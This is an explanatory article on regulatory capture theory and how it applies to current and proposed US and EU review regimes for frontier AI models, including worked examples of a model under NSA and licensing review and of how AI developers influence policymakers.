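# Regulatory capture in the oversight of frontier AI: investigations, licensing and mandatory review

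## What is regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. The term covers more than corruption. A legislature can pass a weak law because lobbyists for the affected firms wrote most of it, an inspector who hopes for a job in the industry can overlook a violation, and a conscientious official can come to see every question as the firms see it. Scholars developed the idea mainly by studying American railways, airlines, trucking and banks. Advocates of strict rules now use it to explain why regulators fail to prevent disasters, while advocates of free markets use it to explain why laws that politicians present as public protection end up protecting established firms from competition. Both arguments also appear in debates over the companies that build the most capable artificial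 intelligence (AI) systems.

### Bernstein, Stigler and their successors

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that as it aged it would be increasingly inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) trace the letter's influence on the first scholars of capture. They also note that it proves little, since it records only what one interested observer expected.

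In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, the political scientist Marver Bernstein (1955) turned Olney's hunch into a general account of a commission's life cycle, which can unfold without anyone planning it. Public anger over some abuse builds for years until the legislature creates a commission. The young commission has zeal but little experience, and well-organised firms fight it at every step. Then the public loses interest. The commission's staff now deal with the firms every day and hardly ever with anyone else, and they settle into routines that avoid conflict. In old age the commission mostly defends the industry's existing arrangements.

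Capture may be reversible. In Weingast's (1978) model, an agency's policy responds to what wins elections, so producers dominate when voters stop caring about the issue, and a captured agency can recover when voters start caring again. Bernstein's later article, *The Regulatory Process*, added a complication that applies to safety regulation in particular. No company wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so the agency's idea of the public interest and the company's idea of its business interest tend to converge. Where the technology is untested and changes quickly, regulating an industry may become indistinguishable from promoting it. But a company can agree with its regulator about a danger and still disagree about how long a delay is worth accepting to reduce it.

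In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries obtain from political parties in exchange for votes and money, rather than something they come to control as agencies age. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An industry that wins a cash subsidy has to share it with every newcomer the subsidy attracts, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry instead. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

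Stigler's explanation for why a democracy grants such favours, even when they cost the public more than the industry gains, is that a few firms share the gains while the losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule would be worth $300 million to three firms and would cost 100 million customers $4 each. The country would lose $100 million overall, and well-informed voters would reject the rule in a referendum, but none is held. Each firm stands to gain about $100 million, so a lobbying campaign that raises the rule's chance of passing by only ten percentage points is worth up to $10 million to one firm, even if the other two contribute nothing. Stopping the same campaign is worth 40 cents to a customer. Finding out that the rule exists, working out its effects and writing to a legislator would take time worth far more than that, and nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.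 A legislator who votes for the rule gains the support of three firms and loses few votes, because hardly any customer will choose a candidate because of $4. Stigler took this reasoning about small and large groups from the economist Mancur Olson, as his Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman recounted in an essay for ProMarket (2021).

Stigler claimed more than his evidence showed. He looked at the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on the dates when states began to license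 eleven occupations, gave results that he called "not robust". A critique that ProMarket published fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Peltzman generalised the model in 1976 by giving consumers some weight. In his version a regulator sets a price so as to win the most political support. Call the support M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit at that price. Support rises with profit, because producers are grateful, and falls as the price rises, because consumers are not. The regulator's best price satisfies

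−∂M/∂p = ∂M/∂π × dπ/dp,

which means that the support lost through a slightly higher price equals the support gained through the extra profit. The best price therefore lies below the one that a monopolist would charge. At the monopoly price profit has reached its peak, so a small cut costs the industry next to nothing and pleases every consumer. Producers in this model usually win something, and they never win everything.

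Later economists studied what happens inside the agency. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed this work, much of which uses a three-tier model. A legislature wants to control a firm but cannot observe its true costs, so it employs an agency to discover them. The agency's findings can cost the firm money, and the firm can reward officials who keep quiet. Dal Bó also covered models in which firms offer officials future jobs, lobby by supplying information, or make threats. He considered evidence on the causes and consequences of capture scarce. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true, though less so than before.

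### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss respond to the shortage of evidence with a three-part test. Anyone who alleges capture must first define the public interest specifically enough that a critic could show the definition is wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough, nor is showing that it benefited, since every regulation benefits somebody.

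Some well-known stories of regulatory capture don't meet the requirement to show intent and action. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers saw this as a favour to established stations, which wanted fewer competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the historical record that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. They also found that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision as a way to keep costs down and preserve the quality of existing broadcasts.

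Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high bar will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think mistaken diagnoses are far more common. Firms do not usually publish their intentions, so a failure to prove capture by this test in a current dispute is only weak evidence that none took place.

Capture also varies in degree. Capture is weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse than it should be but the public is still better off than without it. It is strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regime. Moss and Carpenter express this as B − K − C, where B is the regulation's benefits, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. If any positive net benefit is enough to justify a regulation, capture is weak while the result is above zero and strong once it falls below. Suppose a safety regime prevents $500 million of harm a year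 and costs $200 million. If industry pressure removes $120 million of the benefit, the public still gains $180 million a year, so capture is weak. If it removes $350 million, the public loses $50 million a year and needs a different regime or none.

When Stigler and many of his followers found capture, they were quick to argue for deregulation. If strong capture is rare, as Moss and Carpenter suspect, that inference usually fails. People who agree about how much influence an industry has can also disagree about what to do, because someone who thinks a regime prevents catastrophes will tolerate more capture before scrapping it than someone who doubts the danger.

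### Rules too weak and rules that shut out rivals

Stigler worried about entry-barring capture, in which firms use oversight to keep competitors out. Incumbents, the firms already in the market, gain at the expense of entrants, the firms trying to get in, and customers pay more. Weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", leaves an industry with too little oversight. Legislators may write lax rules, or an agency may not enforce strict ones. One of the less visible methods is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised.

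Each kind of capture should produce a different pattern of behaviour. If an industry is weakening its oversight, large and small firms should lobby on the same side, inspections and penalties should become rarer, and compliance should become cheaper for every firm while the public bears more risk. If incumbents are using oversight as a barrier to entry, large firms should request, or at least defend, demanding rules while smaller firms object. Fewer new firms should appear, and the remaining firms should earn more.

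Carpenter and Moss expect firms to find it easier to organise for capture that weakens regulation, because lower costs help every firm, while a barrier to entry helps some at the expense of others. They believe this weakening kind is now considerably more common, partly because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and applies across many industries at once. Opinion on AI is divided in the same way. The policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mainly feared absent, weak or lopsided regulation, whereas the law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), expects new technology laws to entrench the largest companies.

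A rule can burden small firms without anyone having captured it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples, the US requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective and the bank rules of 2010. Both may do good on balance, but both impose fixed costs that large firms can bear more easily. Legislators who mistake this side effect for capture may repeal a useful rule. Reform is also harder when one law contains both kinds of capture, for instance by requiring a lot of paperwork, which small firms can hardly afford, and very little testing, which large firms would rather avoid. Cutting the paperwork would help entrants, but repealing the whole law would also free large firms from the little testing it requires.

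### Influence without bribes

Cultural capture occurs when regulators adopt the industry's way of thinking. Engstrom (2013) describes it as a "creeping colonization of ideas" and contrasts it with the older account, in which organised groups win because they have more at stake. The legal scholar James Kwak, in his chapter for Carpenter and Moss's volume, stresses that captured officials believe they are serving the public and that the industry's agenda is the best way to do it. This makes cultural capture very hard to prove, because an official may also agree with an industry when its arguments are good. Carpenter and Moss count a change in the climate of opinion as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it.

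Information capture arises because firms know more about their products than regulators do. If an agency needs to know how often a valve fails, the manufacturer decides which tests to run, which results to volunteer and how to describe them, so it can mislead the agency without lying. Outside experts are a partial remedy, though the economist Luigi Zingales has asked whether academics in his own field are also subject to capture. The political scientist Nolan McCarty concludes that when a subject is complex enough, an agency that relies on the industry for information may produce results that favour the industry but are still better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Moss and Carpenter add that some regulators escape the problem, citing American drug regulation, where the process itself generates useful information.

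In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle offered a third account, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". His example was laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists publicly support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the legal shops close for the day. The two groups need not meet or even approve of each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers can reward them for it. Yandle's model is a reason to look closely at a rule's details, because a group that wants the profit will care which version passes, while a group that wants the moral result may accept several. It is not a reason to dismiss the Baptists, who may be right about alcohol even if others profit from the law.

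### Frontier models and four forms of oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Each law sets its own threshold for which models count. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating oversight there: new and dangerous capabilities are likely to appear at the frontier first, and few firms work there. Ball also warns that a fixed threshold covers more developers as the technology advances, eventually including small firms that may be unable to comply. He would therefore regulate the company as a whole instead of the individual model.

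Frontier AI has several features that favour capture. There are few firms, they hold most of the technical knowledge, and the technology changes quickly. But the comparison with the $4 rule is imperfect, because people who fear a catastrophe have much more at stake than customers who overpay slightly, and according to Weingast, an aroused public can make an agency less favourable to the industry it regulates.

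Governments can oversee frontier developers in four main ways, and each gives the firms a different opening.

Disclosure means a developer must publish information about its models, test results and handling of risks, or report it to an agency. It costs little and leaves officials few decisions to make. Its weakness is that the company writes the account, which can be vague if the law is vague.

In an audit, an outside assessor from the government or a private firm checks whether a developer is meeting a standard. Ball proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Competition could improve the auditors' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient auditor, so Ball includes safeguards against this.

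Under mandatory pre-release review, the developer must by law submit a model for examination before the public can use it. Licensing, the strictest form of pre-release review, bars the developer or the model from operating without official approval. The power to refuse approval makes licensing effective against a dangerous model, but an incumbent would most like to see that power used against a rival. If the reviewer is too lenient, approval can reassure the public about a model that nobody has examined properly.

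An investigation is an inquiry into a particular firm's conduct, usually after an incident or a complaint. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but investigators can ask about actual events and, where the law allows, compel the firm to hand over documents. They also have wide discretion over which firm to investigate, how hard to press and when to stop. A company that wants leniency needs to influence only a few of these decisions, and if the agency drops a case, outsiders may never learn why.

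## What reviews of frontier models are required or proposed?

As of 4 December 2026, no federal law in the United States required developers to submit frontier models for review before release. President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme, three states had passed laws on disclosure or audits, and the European Union had powers it could use mainly after a model reached the market. Members of Congress had proposed much more, some in bills, which committees can take up, and others in discussion drafts or outlines, which Congress cannot vote on until a member introduces them. Any bill that has not passed before 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, lapses.

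### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers give federal agencies their most capable models to test. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, and disagreement within the administration over how much oversight was right delayed the signing. The final order states expressly that it does not require licensing, preclearance or permits. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes the purpose as cybersecurity testing and thinks the executive branch may yet impose some form of review before launch.

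Developers can stay out of the scheme without breaking any rule, and those that take part can release a model even if it does badly. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that by early August officials had finished the testing framework but had not disclosed its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators objected to informal federal pressure on particular releases and asked for a public process based on a statute. Capture is hard to detect under an unpublished framework because outsiders can't check whether developers with similar models were treated similarly.

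### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

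Under SB 53, the developer chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. No official can refuse a release, so there is no need for an appeals process.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that an independent auditor examine a developer's compliance every year from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An annual audit can find that a company ignored its own procedures, but its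 timing isn't tied to the release of new models.

The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus in these state laws and in international approaches around safety frameworks that developers publish and carry out. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants to go further, and on 18 November released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals, separate from the laws on private verifiers and auditors that California has already passed.

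### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Individual firms could lobby the Commission over both decisions.

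In the EU, a company evaluates its own frontier model and may release it without prior approval. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

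The gap between the European and Californian thresholds matters for smaller developers. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations,

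which is above the EU's line and below California's. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so more training could bring the same model within its scope.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under their bill, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) to write rules defining which "covered foundation models" need a review. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

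NSA staff would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that the government should do this work because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

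The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a weakness in a similar deadline in a blueprint from OpenAI. If a company may release its model when the evaluator runs out of time, the requirement "binds in proportion to" the evaluator's capacity. A deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it also gives any company that dislikes the review a reason to keep the reviewing agency short of staff. This would be weakening capture, which companies could achieve through the agency's budget without changing the bill.

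Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a milder review. Under his Secure AI Act, developers would have to give the government access, but they would not need approval and could ignore the advice that followed. King & Spalding explain that the bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, without a fixed compute threshold. The bill would therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the bill required it to be tested.

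### The FRONTIER Act, as introduced and as revised

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with an under secretary, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to Trahan's office (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The public would see a redacted version of the audit report.

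The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published on Trahan's website, would require very large developers to undergo a second examination, called an "assessment". A licensed independent verification organisation would review whether the developer's framework, governance and risk-monitoring are adequate. The assessor has to judge the company's plan itself, whereas an auditor can confirm that the company followed its plan even if the plan is bad.

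*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power. As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from creating significant new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. If federal enforcement proved weak, states could no longer compensate with stricter rules of their own in those areas.

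Trahan's revision of 19 November reverses that, keeping state laws that protect the public more and displacing only weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The same article noted on 26 November that a summary had been released but the bill text had not. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the least prescriptive of the three main proposals before Congress because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Under it, the government could still block a dangerous model.

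### Approval before release, and evaluators inside the company

The MONITOR Act, a licensing bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed that developers take part in a federal safety evaluation before any commercial use, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

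The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November in a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including use by the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

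SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. As a side effect, if the leading company and its closest rival were both held to the same percentage improvement each year, the rival could never catch up.

Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the power to order emergency halts would start almost at once. Money is another problem. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in salary, equipment and overheads, that budget would pay for 40 evaluators and nothing else.

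### Other proposals and the chances of a law

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), before January. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Taken literally, the revenue threshold would exclude a new system in its first year on sale.

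Two further plans exist only as frameworks. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to license the companies themselves. Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and a new authority would grant charters to smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. A firm seeking to keep out a competitor would then have to lobby hundreds of legislators instead of a single regulator.

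In September Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Companies could have gone to federal court if the government tried to block a release. Trump said at the time that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

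The president's opposition still matters after the November elections. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so any of these bills would need either the president's signature or substantial Republican support.

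### The regimes side by side

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally allows a developer to ask a federal court to review a federal agency's final decision, unless Congress has excluded such review. In the table, "court by default" means this kind of review.

| Regime and status | Scope | Who tests | Standard | Timing | After a bad result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | No pass mark | Up to 30 days | Developer may still release | Nothing to appeal |
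| California SB 53 (law, in force) | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Developer | Its own published framework | Report at release; incidents within 15 days | No power to refuse release; fines for violations | Developer can contest fines in court |
| New York RAISE Act (law, from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Developer | Its own published framework | Incidents within 72 hours | No power to refuse release; fines for violations | Developer can contest fines in court |
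| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Frontier developers | Developer, with an independent auditor | Compliance with the law | Annual audit | Audit does not decide on release | No release decision to appeal |
| EU AI Act (law, in force) | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Duties in the Act | Notice within two weeks; no wait for approval | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | EU courts |
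| American AI Security Act (bill) | Models that Commerce Department rules define | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer must generally follow recommendations | Court by default |
| FRONTIER Act (bill; revised summary keeps stronger state laws) | Large and very large frontier developers | Auditors and independent verification organisations | Developer's framework, within federal minimum requirements | Annual audit | Government can block dangerous models | Court by default |
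| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for federal approval | Before release | No release | Court by default |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Before internal or external use | Commerce secretary can block release | Court by default |

### One model in the NSA review

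Suppose the American AI Security Act is law, and a company with 300 employees and no other product has just finished the model from the earlier calculation, which took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The company hopes to release it in March 2028.

The company must first find out whether its model is above the threshold. It can release the model at once if the Commerce Department's rules cover only models above 10²⁶ operations, but has to wait for the NSA if the threshold is 10²⁵. A larger competitor therefore has a reason to argue for the lower threshold, perhaps with good safety arguments. The definition of a "substantial modification" matters even more. An incumbent often improves a model that the NSA has already reviewed, so a narrow definition would spare it many later reviews, while an entrant's first model would always need one.

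The company gives the NSA access on 1 March. Officials now choose the tests, and small choices can change the result. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on any single attempt, an examiner who lets it try once will probably see it fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If examiners gave one company's model a single attempt and another's 50, they could make the first look much safer even if the two were equally dangerous. The company can also influence the choice of tests, because it supplies the information about its training and earlier safety work.

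By the end of March, the NSA has recommended that the company restrict access to the model's hacking abilities. If the Commerce Department's rules allow waivers, the company may ask to launch before it has finished the work. An official might grant a waiver because the military urgently needs the model. That could be a sound reason, but such waivers would tend to help companies that already have defence contracts and know which officials to contact.

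The first 30 days end on 31 March and an extension would end on 30 April. If the NSA misses the deadline, the company may release the model, so a lenient official can help a developer by letting time pass, without signing an approval that might later be embarrassing. A hostile official could delay a release by declaring the submission incomplete and restarting the clock, if the rules allow it. Honest officials may also run out of time. Two NSA teams that each need 45 days per review could finish about 16 reviews a year. If developers submitted 24 models and major updates in a year, the NSA would have to choose about eight to leave without a finished review.

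If the company rejects the recommendation, it could go to court. The government might argue that a recommendation is not a final decision, but that argument failed in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), where the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a wildlife agency's nominally advisory opinion because the opinion had legal consequences. A lawsuit would probably take longer than the review itself, though, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess an intelligence agency about national security. For a small company, following a doubtful recommendation may cost less than suing, even if it would win.

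### The same model under MONITOR

If the MONITOR Act were in force instead, the threshold would decide whether the company needs a licence. An independent verification organisation would test the model, and the regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve it. The outcome would then depend partly on who does the testing. If only a few verification organisations are licensed and they have spent years working with the largest developers, they will know those developers' systems well and may take longer to test an unfamiliar one. The regulator could produce the same effect by approving only testing methods that suit the incumbents' models. Waivers would also matter more, because a provisional approval would let one company start selling while its rivals waited.

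A missed deadline under MONITOR has the opposite effect from one under the NSA bill, where a slow reviewer helps firms that want weak oversight. Under MONITOR the company needs a positive decision, so it has to keep waiting unless the law treats silence as approval. A company that spends $15 million a month and has $60 million in the bank would run out of money after four months, while an incumbent in the same queue could keep selling its previous model. Delay under MONITOR therefore benefits firms that already have approved products, which makes capture that bars entry the greater worry.

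A refusal is clearly a final decision, so the company could challenge it in court more easily than under the NSA bill. Even if the company won, the model might not be released, because judges who find a mistake usually send the case back to the same agency for a new decision.

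## How do AI developers influence the people who oversee them?

Officials who write the rules for reviewing frontier models must decide where to set the threshold, and examiners must decide which tests to run. Developers can influence these decisions long before anyone examines a model. They can suggest what a law should require, supply the facts it is based on, pay for research, hire officials and help write technical standards. Most of this is legal, and some of it improves the rules.

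### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy (such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academics in ten, and selective disclosure of information in nine. Officials' deference to people with high social or technical status came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Deliberate procedural delay came up in only one.

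Most of these experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on a definition of the public interest, which is the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The counts measure how many people in a small group held a belief, and some channels of influence are easier to notice than others. Anyone can hear an executive's speech about competition with China, but few people would know that a company was deliberately stalling a standards committee.

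*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two annotators read each of 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

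The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in about ten of the 25 articles from the forum (40 per cent) but only about two of the 75 from Reuters (3 per cent). The annotators also found the categories hard to apply. Before discussing their disagreements, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the categories are broader than regulatory capture. For example, a company that ignores copyright law when it collects training data has not necessarily influenced the law or its enforcement.

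Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or to identify its causes. Press reports can establish that a meeting or appointment took place, and experts can explain why it might matter. To show causation, as Carpenter and Moss require, an investigator would also need to know what the company asked for, who received the request and how the text changed afterwards.

### Setting the agenda

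A company sets the agenda when officials start from its description of a problem or its preferred solution. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. Some experts in Wei's interviews worried that voluntary commitments like these would set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later turned this company practice into a legal duty by requiring large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

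It is harder to say whether the companies gained from this. SB 53 lets the state enforce a promise that developers could previously drop. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they then avoid further compliance spending while their competitors have to reach the same level. Legislators may also have copied the frameworks simply because no better-tested model was available.

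Companies can also influence which considerations officials treat as important. Birhane and colleagues found arguments that could justify weaker oversight in 49 of the 100 articles they studied. The most common were the claim that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape, in 15. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls this a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation and points to a complete reversal in the US government's position.

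Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers have come to believe that removing safeguards will make their country safer by helping it to dominate AI before a rival does. This explanation doesn't depend on an industry campaign, although the experts in Wei's interviews reported that companies regularly use the same argument with officials. A minister who repeats the argument may have heard it from a lobbyist or a general, or come up with it independently.

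Developers can also set the agenda less visibly, by turning a political argument into a technical one. The former staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce new ones. Technical detail often improves a rule, but it also excludes affected groups that have no engineers.

### Supplying the facts

According to Dickinson, policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for help, and those companies have their own interests. Hiring independent experts is difficult because companies pay more. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, writes that each of the usual remedies has a drawback. For example, borrowing staff from companies builds an agency's expertise but raises concerns about the revolving door.

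Suppose officials are deciding whether models need testing for a certain danger. A developer has run twenty experiments but tells them only about the five that went well. The officials conclude that the danger is small and leave it out of the rule. Nobody then has to test for it, so no new evidence of their mistake appears. Wei's interviewees gave real examples of developers choosing what to disclose, such as OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, but they did not trace that decision to a weaker rule.

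Public comments are one of the few places outsiders can see what companies tell regulators. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite written comments and consider them before deciding. In the November preprint *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and supplementary files, and used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

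Businesses cited less in their comments to agencies than any other kind of organisation, which suggests that they were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. A business comment of average length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

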